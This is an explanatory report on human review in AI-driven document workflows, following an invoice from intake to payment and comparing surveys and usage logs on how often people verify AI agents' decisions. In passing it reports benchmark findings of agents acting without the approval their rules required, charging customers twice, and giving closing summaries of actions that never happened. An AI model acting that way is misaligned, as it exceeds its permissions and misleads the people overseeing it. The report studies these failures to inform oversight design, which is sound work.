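# Human review in AI-driven document workflows: how often people verify, what review costs, and what unreviewed errors cost

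## What an AI document workflow does and where a person can check it

A document workflow is the sequence of steps between a document's arrival or drafting and the action an organisation takes on it, such as a payment, a claim decision or a court filing. AI systems now sort incoming mail, read scans, copy figures into databases, draft replies and sometimes take the final action. An AI system that uses tools to take actions, rather than only producing text for a person to use, is called an agent.

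Organisations put review steps only at certain points, because having a person repeat all of the software's work would save no time. At a review step, a person must confirm, correct or reject an AI output before the workflow continues. Straight-through processing means that an item runs from start to finish without a person reviewing it.

Supplier invoices are a small example of the whole sequence, because an invoice has few fields, can usually be compared with an order, and leads to a payment.

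### One invoice from mailbox to payment

Suppose a furniture maker orders 40 cartons of hinges at €31 a carton. The supplier emails an invoice for 40 cartons, charging €1,240.00 plus 20% tax of €248.00, for a total of €1,488.00. But the warehouse counted only 36 cartons on delivery.

At intake, the software has to pick up the email and classify the attachment as an invoice rather than a quotation or a reminder. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes an agent in the company's Business Central accounting software that does this by monitoring a mailbox and importing each PDF. The agent skips any email with more than ten attachments and does not process PDFs longer than ten pages, so an invoice can go unpaid even when the software has misread nothing. Unpaid suppliers then tend to send a second copy, which the Washington State Auditor's Office's *Accounts Payable Guide* (2021), written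 for local governments, describes as a common cause of duplicate payments.

Reading turns the image of the page into text. Traditional optical character recognition (OCR) works character by character. Many organisations are replacing it with vision-language models, which generate text from images and sometimes correct what is on the page instead of copying it. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) altered about 5% of the characters on pages of web text and had 15 systems transcribe the result. When they scrambled the inner letters of English words, traditional OCR never restored a word to its usual spelling. Qwen3.5-4B did so for 27% of the scrambled words, olmOCR-2-7B for 59% and Gemini-3-Flash for none. The test pages held ordinary prose, so these percentages do not carry over to part numbers or supplier names. Still, an odd-looking string on an invoice is quite often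 correct, and a model that "corrects" it could introduce an error.

Extraction assigns the text to named fields, such as supplier, invoice number, quantity, tax, total and due date. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) describes a system in which a router picks a parsing method according to the invoice's complexity, foreign-language text is translated into English, and a language model fills a fixed list of fields. The model can attach a confidence score to each field, meant to show how likely the value is to be correct. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, gives typical errors: 1,250.00 becomes 12,500.00, a minus sign disappears, or a tax amount ends up with the wrong invoice. Checking the arithmetic catches some of these errors. If the software records the hinge invoice's total as €1,438.00, for example, net and tax no longer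 add up to it. But this check can't detect that the software has filed the invoice under a different supplier with a similar name. A failed check also doesn't prove that the software misread the invoice, since the supplier may have added up wrongly.

Matching compares the extracted values with other records. The Washington State Auditor's Office recommends a three-way match, which compares quantities and prices on the purchase order, the receiving document and the invoice. In this example, the order and the invoice both show 40 cartons, but the receiving document shows 36. A two-way match, which leaves out the receiving document, would miss the difference. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists, among its business agents, one that does this matching and takes account of tolerances, limits, earlier invoices and customer-specific rules. With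 a tolerance of 10%, a company would pay for all 40 cartons, €148.80 too much. Microsoft's agent does not support order matching, approval flows or anomaly detection, so a company that uses it needs other software or a person for this stage.

The next step is to decide whether to pay in full, pay for 36 cartons, hold the invoice or reject it. The AI may recommend one of these actions or carry it out, and it may also determine who must approve the payment. It can get these decisions wrong even when every value is correct. *TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) attributes failures of working agents to errors and gaps in the material that guides them, such as instructions, knowledge bases and tool descriptions. Suppose the furniture maker has lowered the amount above which a manager must sign invoices, but the agent's instructions still give the old figure. The agent can then read and match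 an invoice correctly but send it on without the manager's signature.

An error at the payment stage reaches someone's bank account. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four current models on 50 tasks at two simulated banks, with each model attempting each task eight times. In 27 of the 32 attempts at one task, the agent charged a customer twice for the same fees, because it had already deducted them from the credits it posted. Nine tasks required approval before the agent acted. Agents carried out the action in 255 attempts at these tasks and broke the approval rule in 41, 31 of them by acting with no approval at all. One model, Grok 4.7, never did so.

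Payment systems also give unclear replies, and an agent then has to find out whether the money moved. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AGIBenchmark* with 15 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). On twelve tasks the system returned an ambiguous status, and the operation had actually taken effect in half the runs. In 235 of the 310 runs where the ambiguity arose, the agent neither successfully looked up the resulting state nor successfully retried. Agents completed 14 of 180 runs when the operation had silently failed, compared with 70 of 180 under ordinary conditions. Three of the models completed no task even with clear information, so the totals probably understate how well the best systems would do. Stronger models still face the risk, because retrying without checking can pay the supplier twice and not retrying can leave the supplier unpaid. Lonkar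 therefore asks for software in which repeating a step cannot create a second posting.

### Values, text and actions need different checks

An extracted value usually has one right answer, visible on the page, so a reviewer can compare the two. Lonkar distinguishes three versions of a value: the transcript ("1.250,00 EUR" as printed), the normalised value (1250.00, in euros) and the business interpretation (a total due, a tax amount, a credit). A reviewer who sees only the normalised number cannot tell a misread digit from a misplaced decimal point, so Lonkar recommends always showing the relevant piece of the source image with it. Rules can do much of the checking before a person looks at the value.

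Drafted text is harder to check. Suppose the agent writes to the hinge supplier that 36 cartons arrived and asks for a credit note. Every figure in the email may be right, but the email may still cite a contract clause that does not exist or omit that the furniture maker still wants the four missing cartons. Zhu and Cai (2026) argue in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that software can test database fields and transaction receipts by fixed rules, but that no single test establishes that a document is accurate, and an accountable person must retain some of the judgement. That person must also look for omissions, which requires knowing the case as well as the draft. Medical notes and court filings present the same difficulty.

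To check a decision or an action, a reviewer needs information that may not be in the document, such as the current approval limit, who holds authority, and what has already been sent. The decision and its execution also need separate checks. In the 800 single-turn attempts in *Bank-World*, the models reached an acceptable main decision in 574, but did not complete the required actions in 173 of those. The account or the ledger shows whether an action was completed. The agent's closing message is poor evidence of this because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, a booking summary can describe a ticket that nobody issued.

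### Where the person can stand

The strictest arrangement requires a person to approve every item. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* states that the agent only creates drafts and never posts an invoice without a person's explicit approval. Any new supplier record it creates stays blocked until a person unblocks it, because companies usually confirm a new supplier's bank details by phone. A setting can loosen such requirements. Microsoft's overview notes that some steps that were compulsory in the preview release should eventually become optional.

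When people approve only flagged items, the rest go through without review, which is called straight-through processing. AWS's *Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review* describes a service, closed to new customers since 30 July 2026, that sends low-confidence predictions or random samples to people. For forms, a missing important field can also trigger review. A reviewer who sees only flagged items will miss a supplier's name that the model misread with high confidence.

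A person can also check a sample of items after they have been processed. Checking a random 2% of last month's paid invoices is too late to stop those payments, but it includes invoices that were never flagged for review and gives an estimate of how often they are wrong. Money paid in error can sometimes be recovered. The Washington State Auditor's Office mentions contractors who search past payments for duplicates and usually take their fee from what they recover.

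Finally, a person can monitor the workflow with the power to stop it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes oversight as a loop of monitoring, deciding and intervening, where intervening may mean overriding an output or halting the system. Users of Microsoft's agent can stop a task at any point. Someone watching payments may well notice that the daily total has doubled, but is unlikely to notice a small error such as four missing cartons of hinges.

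Writers on oversight often describe these positions as *in* the loop or *on* the loop. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), following a taxonomy by Baum and Laux, places a person in the loop when the process cannot produce an output without that person's contribution, and on the loop when the process runs by itself but the person can prevent, change or override the result. These terms are useful but coarse. Zhu and Cai observe that someone who approves a plan cannot catch a wrong amount in a later step, and that someone who sees every step may miss the one that matters among hundreds. Timing also matters, because a person whom the agent asks after an irreversible payment can no longer stop it.

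*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends human approval for every irreversible action, including purchases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people cannot approve each action in a long chain, and proposes a mixture of approval checkpoints, monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight. The two are compatible if a person approves the payment but not the lookups before it. A strict reading of the guide would still rule out straight-through payment, in which no person approves the invoice. Whether that is sensible for a €40 invoice depends on what the review costs and what an error would cost.

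A human-supervised agent is designed so that a person approves or oversees its actions. The term covers both an agent that needs a signature for every payment and one whose activity someone glances at on a dashboard, so it gives little idea of how much anyone checks.

### A verification rate needs a unit

The verification rate is the share of AI outputs or decisions that a person checks. It depends heavily on what the denominator includes.

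A hypothetical company receives 1,000 invoices in a month, each with 12 fields. The software flags 150 invoices, and a clerk checks four highlighted fields on each one against the page. Managers approve the 300 payments above €5,000 from a list, without opening the invoices. The AI agent performs 20 actions per invoice, such as searching for an order or saving a draft, and needs a person's approval before it finalises a flagged draft or releases a large payment.

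| Unit counted | Total | Checked by a person | Verification rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields | 12,000 | 600 | 5% |
| Documents (invoices opened) | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |
| Payment decisions | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Agent actions | 20,000 | 450 | 2.25% |
| Money paid | €4.2 million | €3.6 million | 86% |
| Organisations that review AI output | 1 | 1 | 100% |

All six rates are correct for the same month. The last one is especially sensitive to how the question is worded. If a questionnaire asked whether people review *every* AI output before the company acts on it, the company would have to answer no, and the rate would fall from 100% to 0%.

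Review rates counted by field and by document differ more when some documents have many more fields than others. If a clerk checks every field of a 90-field invoice and ignores nine invoices with 10 fields each, she has verified half the fields but a tenth of the documents. Lonkar similarly notes that averaging error rates over documents measures something different from averaging them over fields, and that anyone who publishes a figure should specify which they used.

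The word "checks" also covers different kinds of review. The clerk compared a value with its source and the manager saw a name and a total, but each appears as one check in the table.

### Reviewed and correct are different things

The catch rate is the share of AI errors shown to a reviewer that the reviewer notices and corrects. An escaped error is an AI error that reaches the outside world or a later system uncorrected, whether or not someone reviewed it.

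Suppose 40 of the 600 highlighted fields at the invented company are wrong. The clerks correct 30 and confirm 10, for a catch rate of 75%. Another 25 errors are in fields that no clerk was shown, although eight of them are on invoices that a clerk had open. If no later control catches them, 35 errors escape, so the company has corrected fewer than half of its 65 errors despite the 75% catch rate. Even after review, the reviewed fields have a higher error rate (10 in 600, or 1.7%) than the unreviewed ones (25 in 11,400, or 0.2%), because the software sent the clerks the difficult fields.

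Reviewers can also introduce errors, which a catch rate doesn't count. Lonkar recommends that organisations record four outcomes separately: the reviewer corrects a machine error, accepts a machine error, needlessly changes a correct output, or escalates a case that remains ambiguous. These outcomes can't be distinguished from an ordinary approval log, because the entry for a clerk pressing "confirm" looks the same whether the value was right or wrong. Checking whether it was right requires a second, independent look at the source document or the use of deliberately planted errors.

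## What surveys say about verified decisions and supervised agents

Many of the figures on how often people check AI agents come from surveys of executives, usually paid for by software companies. Executives can describe their company's rules fairly well but rarely see what reviewers do with each output. The surveys also use different units. Dynatrace's survey reports a share of decisions, while the others report shares of companies or respondents.

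### The share of decisions that people verify

Dynatrace's *The pulse of agentic AI* (2026) reports that people currently verify 69% of the decisions that AI agents make. Dynatrace sells observability software, which engineers use to monitor their systems. For the report, the research firm Y2 Analytics surveyed 919 senior leaders in November and December 2025. They worked at organisations with annual revenue of at least $100 million and were responsible for AI agents there or directly involved in developing them.

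Dynatrace does not publish the question behind its 69% figure, and it describes the result in two ways. In one place it gives a share of decisions. A few lines later it writes that people validate agents' decisions "for more than two-thirds of respondents", which would be a share of organisations. The two readings can imply very different amounts of checking. Suppose 100 companies each have agents making 1,000 decisions a month. If people verify 69% of the decisions, they check 69,000. If people at 69 of the companies check one decision in ten and nobody at the other 31 checks any, they check 6,900.

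Even if Y2 did ask about decisions, many of the answers were probably estimates, because most respondents would have struggled to know the true figure. They would have needed a log of every decision and whether a person looked at it, similar to the usage data that Anthropic publishes. Only 27% of respondents named comprehensive logs and traces as a way of validating their agents, although 52% use logging, metrics or tracing tools to monitor them.

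Another result from the same survey is hard to reconcile with the 69%. When respondents listed how they validate agents, 47% included human review of outputs and 50% included data quality checks. If the other 53% of organisations review no outputs, the average share of outputs reviewed across all organisations can't exceed 47%, even if the 47% review everything.

Three explanations could reconcile the two numbers. The organisations that review outputs might make far more decisions with agents than the rest. Some respondents may have left out human review because Y2 limited how many measures they could choose (the published percentages add up to 355, or about three and a half choices each). Most likely, though, "verified" covered more than checking individual decisions. Dynatrace describes people validating decisions with "data quality checks, AI drift reviews, intelligent logs and traces"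 (drift is a gradual change in how a model behaves). Someone who looks at a chart of an agent's error rate every morning is overseeing the agent, but has not confirmed, corrected or rejected any particular decision.

Dynatrace gives a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points, which is correct for a yes-or-no question put to a random sample of 919 people. This margin does not cover uncertainty about what the question meant or whether respondents could answer it.

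The survey also covers rather little document work. Seventy percent of respondents use agents in IT operations and system monitoring, 36% in knowledge management and document processing, 28% in finance and accounting, and 12% in legal work. Fewer had these agents in production or close to it: 12% for document processing, 10% for finance and 3% for legal work. The 69% may therefore reflect how engineers handle server alerts more than how clerks handle invoices.

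The direction of this bias is unclear. Respondents expected people to keep a larger role in business applications than in IT, so people may check documents more often than the average. But about half of the agent projects were still pilots or proofs of concept, which companies tend to watch closely, so the rate could fall as these projects go into regular use.

The published sample sizes don't agree either. In the press release for the survey, Dynatrace (2026) lists 380 respondents from Europe, 206 from the United States, 196 from Asia Pacific, 85 from Latin America and 81 from the Middle East, for a total of 948. The country counts in the full report add up to 919, and the discrepancy lies in the North American and European numbers. The 29 extra people could change the 69% only slightly, but the mismatch is a reason for some caution because outsiders can't inspect the survey's method. Dynatrace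 also has a commercial interest, since it argues that manual review limits how far companies can scale their agents and that they need observability software to go further.

*45% of execs limit human AI oversight to high-stakes work* (Gillespie, 2026) allows a rough comparison. It reports a survey for Zapier, whose software connects business applications and can pause a workflow until a person approves the next step. The survey firm Centiment questioned 518 US directors, vice-presidents and top executives in the first week of July 2026. Of these, 26% said people at their company approve every AI action they can feasibly review, 29% said people approve most actions, 30% only high-stakes ones, and 15% none.

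These answers put loose limits on the average verification rate. If the first group approves everything, "most" means anything from half to all, and the companies that step in only for high-stakes actions approve at most half, the average across companies is between 41% (26 plus half of 29) and 70% (26 plus 29 plus half of 30). Dynatrace's 69% is just inside this range, but an average that high would require almost every company to be at the top of its band. The true average could also be below 41%, because "feasible" may exclude most of what a busy agent does. The two surveys covered different companies at different times, so Zapier's results don't disprove Dynatrace's figure, but they make it look high as a share of decisions.

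*Enterprise agents struggle to reach production or find adoption* (2025) summarises *Measuring Agents in Production*, for which Melissa Pan led an academic survey of more than 300 teams with agents in use. The survey found that 68% of the agents run for fewer than ten steps before a person has to step in. This figure is close to Dynatrace's, but it is a share of agents. It suggests that people are often nearby when agents work, but it doesn't show what they do when an agent stops. They might check every step, or only answer a question and let the agent continue.

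### How many companies supervise their agents

Of Dynatrace's 919 respondents, 64% said they were building both fully autonomous and human-supervised agents, 23% only supervised ones, and 13% only autonomous ones. In its press release, Dynatrace states that 87% of organisations are building or deploying agents that require human supervision. That figure is the sum of the 64% and the 23%, so it includes organisations that are also building fully autonomous agents.

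Likewise, 77% of the organisations (64 plus 13) were building at least some fully autonomous agents. A company with one supervised agent for refunds and forty autonomous agents counts towards both the 87% and the 77%. Neither percentage reflects how many agents of each kind a company has or how many decisions they make.

The press release also wrongly states that 13% of organisations "use fully autonomous agents", when 13% is the share building only such agents. Dynatrace's blog post *Autonomous operations hits an inflection point* correctly describes this group as organisations that rely exclusively on autonomous agents. The full report refers to agents that organisations are building, while the press release refers to agents they "deploy" or "use". Because many projects are still pilots, some of the agents in these percentages may never handle real work.

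Zapier's results can also support different headlines. Gillespie's title combines the 30% who step in only for high-stakes actions with the 15% who never step in, for a total of 45% with little or no oversight. In the article, she also reports that 85% of companies have some human approval or oversight, a figure that includes the same 30%.

Zapier's 85% and Dynatrace's 87% together support only the conclusion that, among larger companies that use AI agents, roughly one in seven has no human approval or supervision anywhere. The share is probably higher among companies in general, because Centiment accepted only respondents whose companies had at least 100 employees and a written AI policy. A company without written rules on which AI tools its staff may use is less likely to have rules about who approves an agent's payments.

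### What companies want a person to approve

In Zapier's survey, 66% of companies decide which actions need approval based on regulatory or compliance requirements, 52% on whether an action can be undone, and 49% on its monetary value or business impact. Companies can use more than one criterion, and 62% vary the policy by department or function.

Different criteria can lead to different decisions about the same invoice. A €40 payment to a new supplier is small but hard to get back if the bank details are false, so a company that considers only value would let it through, while one that considers reversibility would stop it. Nearly half of the companies in Zapier's survey do not use reversibility as a criterion.

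In Dynatrace's survey, 45% of respondents had trouble setting clear rules for when an agent may act alone and when it needs approval. This was the most common technical obstacle on the survey's list.

Most of the executives Zapier surveyed would let AI do some tasks without telling them first: 79% would let it update a customer record, 72% schedule a meeting with someone outside the company, 61% post to the company's social media account, and 60% approve a budget line of under $1,000. These figures support the claim that acceptance falls somewhat as the stakes rise, but the last one contradicts Gillespie's own comment that most executives want a human in the room when AI touches the budget.

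All of these answers concern policies and preferences, and staff may act differently. For example, a manager who is required to approve each payment may approve some without looking at them. According to the title of another Zapier article that Gillespie links to, 79% of executives say that employees work around their company's AI governance policies.

*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on an August 2026 survey of 140 people by VentureBeat, a technology news site. VentureBeat asked whether their organisations let agents put code or system changes into production (the live systems that staff and customers use) based on automated tests alone, with no human review. Of all respondents, 27% said their organisations already allowed this for some low-risk agents, 20% were working towards it within a year, and 35% ruled it out for the foreseeable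 future. Another 16% had no autonomous agents, and the rest were unsure. Excluding the 16% without agents, the first three shares become 32%, 24% and 42% (about 49 people).

Approving a software change is different from approving a document. A company may require an engineer to approve every new version of its invoice agent, then let that version pay thousands of invoices unreviewed. Another may release new versions automatically but have a clerk confirm each payment. Based on their answers to VentureBeat's question, the first company would be classed as cautious and the second as permissive, although the second checks far more invoices.

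The survey gives a reason not to rely only on pre-release tests. Among respondents whose organisations run such tests, 61% had, in the previous twelve months, seen at least one agent or AI feature pass them and then cause a failure that customers noticed. Asked which reliability investment they expected to grow most over the next year, 30% of respondents chose human review workflows and 26% chose tools for monitoring live systems. Plumb notes that this difference is not statistically meaningful.

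### Reports of harm, errors and overrides

In Zapier's survey, 38% of executives said their company had suffered negative consequences after using AI tools without human review. Of this group, 54% reported significant time spent correcting or redoing work, 39% delayed or lost revenue, 38% damage to their company's reputation, 38% an employee or team being disciplined or held accountable, and 36% legal, regulatory or compliance consequences. Among all 518 respondents, about 21% reported significant time spent correcting or redoing work, and about 14% reported legal, regulatory or compliance consequences.

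The 38% can't be converted into an error rate, because Zapier does not report how many unreviewed actions the companies' AI tools took. One bad email in a year of correct ones would be enough for a yes. Zapier also publishes no matching figure for harm from reviewed AI work, so the survey can't show how much review would have helped.

At companies that had run into problems, 49% of executives said their workplace has too much oversight of AI workflows, compared with 9% at companies without problems. Gillespie suggests that heavy review may turn into rubber-stamping, or that companies that watch their AI closely may notice more failures. Companies may also have tightened their rules after something went wrong, and executives may now find the new rules excessive. A survey taken at one moment can't separate these explanations because it doesn't establish whether the oversight or the problems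 came first.

Gillespie nevertheless concludes that companies approving every feasible action don't get better output than those that intervene only on high-stakes work, and are "just spending more to get it". The published figures don't support this, because they include no error rate, quality score or review cost for either group. Even a breakdown of the 38% by type of oversight would not show whether he is right, since the harm came from unreviewed work, and companies that review nearly everything have little of it. Companies may also review more because their work is riskier, in which case equal output quality would count in favour of review. A fair test would compare errors and costs on similar work under different review rules. The conclusion also suits Zapier, whose product requests approval only where a customer has required it.

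The survey closest to document work comes from finance. Journal of Accountancy's *Agentic AI is handling more finance work* describes a survey for Maximor, a technology company, of 100 chief financial officers (CFOs) at companies with annual revenue of $50 million to $500 million. Two-thirds called human oversight of AI agents extremely or very critical to accuracy, another 30% called it somewhat critical, and 3% thought it mattered little or not at all. These answers measure how important CFOs think checking is, not how often their staff do it.

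In the same survey, 86% of the CFOs said their finance team had encountered inaccurate or invented data while using AI. Like Zapier's 38%, this figure counts teams that had the problem at least once. It suggests that someone is catching errors, but it doesn't include the errors that nobody noticed.

Some of the CFOs in Maximor's survey were probably counting older automation, or AI tools that only draft and suggest, as "agentic AI". In that survey, 79% of the CFOs said agents handle at least a quarter of the accounting and finance workload, and 28% said half or more. But only 28% of Dynatrace's respondents, all of them involved in agent projects, reported using agents in finance and accounting at all. The samples differ, and smaller companies may have moved faster, but that seems unlikely to explain so wide a gap. If some CFOs did count other tools, the CFOs' views on oversight are not all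 about agents that take actions.

SAS, which sells data and AI software, commissioned the largest of these surveys. It covered 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries, nearly 90% of whom said that agents play some part in decisions at their organisation (Semafor, *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds*, 2026). Gibson's *Trustworthy practices boost companies’ ROI in AI* (2026) adds that 97.2% of users override AI recommendations at least sometimes.

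The 97.2% includes anyone who rejected at least one AI recommendation last year, so it does not measure how often people check. Someone who rejected one recommendation counts the same as someone who rejects ten a day, and the figure could be the same whether people examined 1% of the recommendations or all of them. It also does not measure how many errors people corrected. The most common reason for an override was that the AI could not explain its decision. Semafor notes that respondents gave this reason more than twice as often as they said the output was simply wrong, so some overrides must have replaced correct outputs. In South Africa, the most common reason was inadequate context, at 35.1%.

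Several of the surveys asked about trust, and the answers depend heavily on the wording:

- In SAS's survey, 66% trust agentic AI and 76% trust generative AI.
- In Zapier's, 49% personally trust AI to make most decisions without human review.
- In Maximor's, 14% completely trust AI to deliver accurate data, and another 41% mostly trust it.
- Fortune (2025) reported that 6% of companies fully trust agents to run their core business processes autonomously, while 43% of respondents trust them only with limited or routine tasks. The figures come from a July 2025 survey of 603 leaders by Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, sponsored by the automation company Workato and by Amazon Web Services.

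Someone could say without contradiction that they trust agentic AI but would not let it run the company's core processes alone. Trust is also a poor predictor of how much people check. An accountant may trust the software and still compare every invoice with its order because an auditor will ask for evidence of the comparison.

### Reading the surveys together

| Survey | Who answered | What the figure counts | Result | Sponsor |
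|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynatrace, Nov–Dec 2025 | 919 leaders involved in agent projects, revenue of $100 million or more | Decisions that people verify, or organisations where people verify them | 69% | Dynatrace (observability software) |
| Same survey | Same respondents | Organisations building at least some supervised agents | 87% | Dynatrace |
| Gillespie on Zapier, July 2026 | 518 US executives at companies with an AI policy | Companies where people approve most or all feasible AI actions | 55% | Zapier (automation and approval software) |
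| Plumb on VentureBeat, Aug 2026 | 140 self-selected readers and panel members | Agent-deploying organisations that expect to keep human review of production changes | 42% | VentureBeat (its own research) |
| Journal of Accountancy on Maximor | 100 CFOs, revenue of $50–500 million | CFOs who call human oversight extremely or very critical | Two-thirds | Maximor (technology company) |
| Gibson on SAS, published Sept 2026 | 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries | Users who override AI recommendations at least sometimes | 97.2% | SAS (data and AI software) |

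Every row has a different denominator, so averaging the results would be meaningless. The surveys do agree that most organisations that use agents keep a person involved somewhere, and that many of the same organisations also let some agents act alone or are building agents that will. Common grounds for requiring approval include regulation, reversibility and value. The surveys also agree that most finance teams that use AI have come across errors in its output. These conclusions are reasonably reliable because they don't depend on the exact percentages, although most respondents had a stake in their company's AI projects. None of the surveys gives a verification rate for invoices, claims, medical notes or court filings.

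The surveys also can't establish whether people are checking more or less than before. Dynatrace's 69% from late 2025 and Zapier's 55% from July 2026 can't be used to show a decline, because the first is a share of decisions and the second is a share of companies. VentureBeat's figures seem to show an increase, with the share of agent-deploying organisations that expected to keep human review rising from 20% in July 2026 to 42% in August. This comparison deserves a closer look because VentureBeat asked the same question both times.

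Plumb describes the rise as statistically significant. August's respondents included more people with the final say on AI purchases (53%, up from 44%), which alone might have changed the result. But the shift also appears within that group, where the share whose organisations allowed unreviewed production changes, or were building towards them, fell from 88% to 61%. However, VentureBeat surveyed a separate, self-selected group of readers and panel members each month, and a significance test cannot correct for differences in who volunteers. Plumb cautions that the results may not reflect the wider market.

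June's figure makes a steady trend look even less likely. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), which covers 157 enterprises, reports that 66% allowed or were working towards releases with no human review. The figure was 75% in July, when Renascence puts the sample at 108 enterprises, and 56% in August. Companies' policies are unlikely to have loosened and then tightened that much within three months. The percentages may also have different bases. The 56% excludes organisations without autonomous agents and would be 47% if they were included, whereas VentureBeat presents the 66% as a share of organisations and mentions no exclusion.

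SAS's *Study: Trust in GenAI surges globally despite gaps in AI safeguards* reports that 33% of respondents expressed "complete trust" in agentic AI. When SAS repeated the survey a year later, 66% said they trusted it. Trust may have grown, but the increase could come entirely from dropping the word "complete".

Executives' forecasts add little evidence of a trend. In Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), 61% of leaders expect most of the agents in use within four years to be generally autonomous, with people overseeing them. This is compatible with VentureBeat's respondents wanting to keep human approval of production changes, because people can oversee agents and still approve their riskiest actions. Measuring a trend would require repeatedly asking the same companies the same question about the same kind of work, and preferably comparing their answers with a count of reviewed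 items from their systems.

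## What usage logs and deployments record

Software that runs an AI agent usually logs each action, such as a search, a file edit or a message. A researcher who counts log entries doesn't have to rely on executives' guesses about how often their staff check, and can choose the unit of measurement in advance. But a log covers only the system that keeps it, and someone still has to decide which entries count as human involvement. Companies also publish figures from deployments, such as the share of insurance claims they pay without a person's involvement. These figures have a clearer unit, but the company that publishes them usually also runs the system.

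### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions by an agent, such as running code or looking up a record. The company drew them at random in late 2025 and early 2026 from its public API, through which customers' software uses its Claude models. Of these, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Safeguards include restricted permissions as well as approval requirements, so an agent that can't delete files may count towards the 80% even if nobody looks at its work.

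Claude made these classifications by reading, for each call, the customer's standing instructions to the model and the conversation up to that point, then judging whether a person was taking part. Privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from inspecting the sampled data, but they tested the method by hand where they could. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none, for instance when an agent was only moderating or analysing a message from a person. It could make the same mistake when an invoice agent reads a supplier's email, since the supplier is not supervising the agent.

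For this reason, Anthropic describes its estimates as an upper bound on human involvement, but that is true only of involvement that appears in the conversation. A customer's staff may review the work later in their own system, where Anthropic can't observe them. Microsoft's invoice agent, for example, leaves drafts in the accounting software for a person to approve, and a log of a model's tool calls could show the drafting without the approval. The share of actions that someone eventually reviews could therefore be higher or lower than 73%. Some of the calls probably came from tests rather than real work, and the classifications don't separate the two.

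A person can also be in the loop "in some way" without reviewing any output, for example by only setting the goal. Zhu and Cai argue that evaluations of oversight should measure what people detect, how well they intervene and how long they take, not just whether an approval button exists.

The 0.8% share of irreversible calls is only partly reassuring. If an agent makes 19 harmless lookups and then pays a supplier, only 5% of its calls are irreversible, but every invoice still ends in a payment. The sample contains only about 8,000 irreversible calls, so the overall 73% would barely change whether people approved all of them or none.

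### Why 73% and 69% are different quantities

Anthropic's 73% and the 69% in Dynatrace's survey measure different things, and a company could score very high on one and very low on the other. Suppose a clerk at the furniture maker tells an agent to process an invoice. The agent makes 20 tool calls and pays the supplier, and nobody verifies the decision to pay. Claude could still classify all 20 calls as having a human in the loop, because the clerk's instruction is part of the conversation.

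Suppose the agent runs overnight on a timer, and the next morning the clerk checks every proposed payment against its invoice in the accounting software. Claude would find no sign of a person in any of the calls, even though the clerk checked every payment.

The populations differ too. Dynatrace asked leaders at large organisations about their own agents, and its figure may be a share of organisations. Anthropic classified traffic from its own customers, whatever their size. The similarity between the two percentages is best treated as a coincidence.

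The measured rate of human involvement depends heavily on how involvement is defined. In September 2025, Anthropic reported from its usage logs that 77% of business uses of its API followed automation patterns, compared with about 50% of uses of its chat product. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025), these patterns often included "full task delegation". A person who delegates a whole task can still count as being in the loop, because they asked for it, so these figures do not show that human involvement rose from 23% of uses in 2025 to 73% a few months later.

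### How little of the sample is document work

Software engineering makes up 49.7% of the February sample, back-office automation 9.1%, and finance and accounting 4.0%. Anthropic shows the breakdown in a chart, and these values are listed in Cosmic's *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a software vendor's blog post. SaaStr's *AI Agents in Sales and Finance Aren't Behind, They're Just Next* gives 0.9% for legal work.

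Back-office, finance and legal work make up 14% of the calls. The overall rate would still be 73% if people took part in none of those calls and 85% of the rest, or in all of them and slightly below 73% of the rest. The average is therefore almost useless for estimating how often people supervise agents that handle documents. Sampling by tool call also gives long tasks more weight. A coding agent that edits files 200 times contributes 200 calls, while an agent that reads one invoice and saves a draft contributes two.

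The concentration in software extends beyond Anthropic's customers. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examined about 177,000 tools that developers had published for agents and found that 67% were for software development and IT and 18% for finance and business management. These shares count tools regardless of how heavily they are used, but downloads were even more concentrated in software. High-stakes financial occupations had more tools for taking actions than expected from the researchers' overall trend.

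Newer logs include much more office work. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) classified 1.2 million sessions of the company's agent for office tasks, all from May 2026. Business process and operations accounted for 33.4% of sessions, software development for 8.7%, document processing and extraction for 4.1%, and legal and compliance work for 1.3%. Anthropic published no figure for human review in these sessions, so the best available log of office work has no figure to compare with the 73%.

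### Less involvement in complex tasks

In the February study, Claude identified human involvement in 87% of tool calls on minimal-complexity tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of those on high-complexity tasks, such as writing a compiler.

Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. The method may also have contributed, because Claude estimated both complexity and involvement from the same text. A long record with no recent user message might look both more complex and less supervised.

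If document work followed the same pattern, people would be least involved where judgement matters most, such as in a disputed insurance claim. That isn't certain, because a person may check a complex task once, at the end. Complexity also differs from stakes, since paying a €200,000 invoice can be very simple.

### Experienced coders approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic studied how people supervise agents using sessions from Claude Code, its coding agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval, which lets the agent proceed without asking, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that share had risen to over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the stretch of work before the agent stops), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic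 interprets this as a shift from approving actions in advance to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary.

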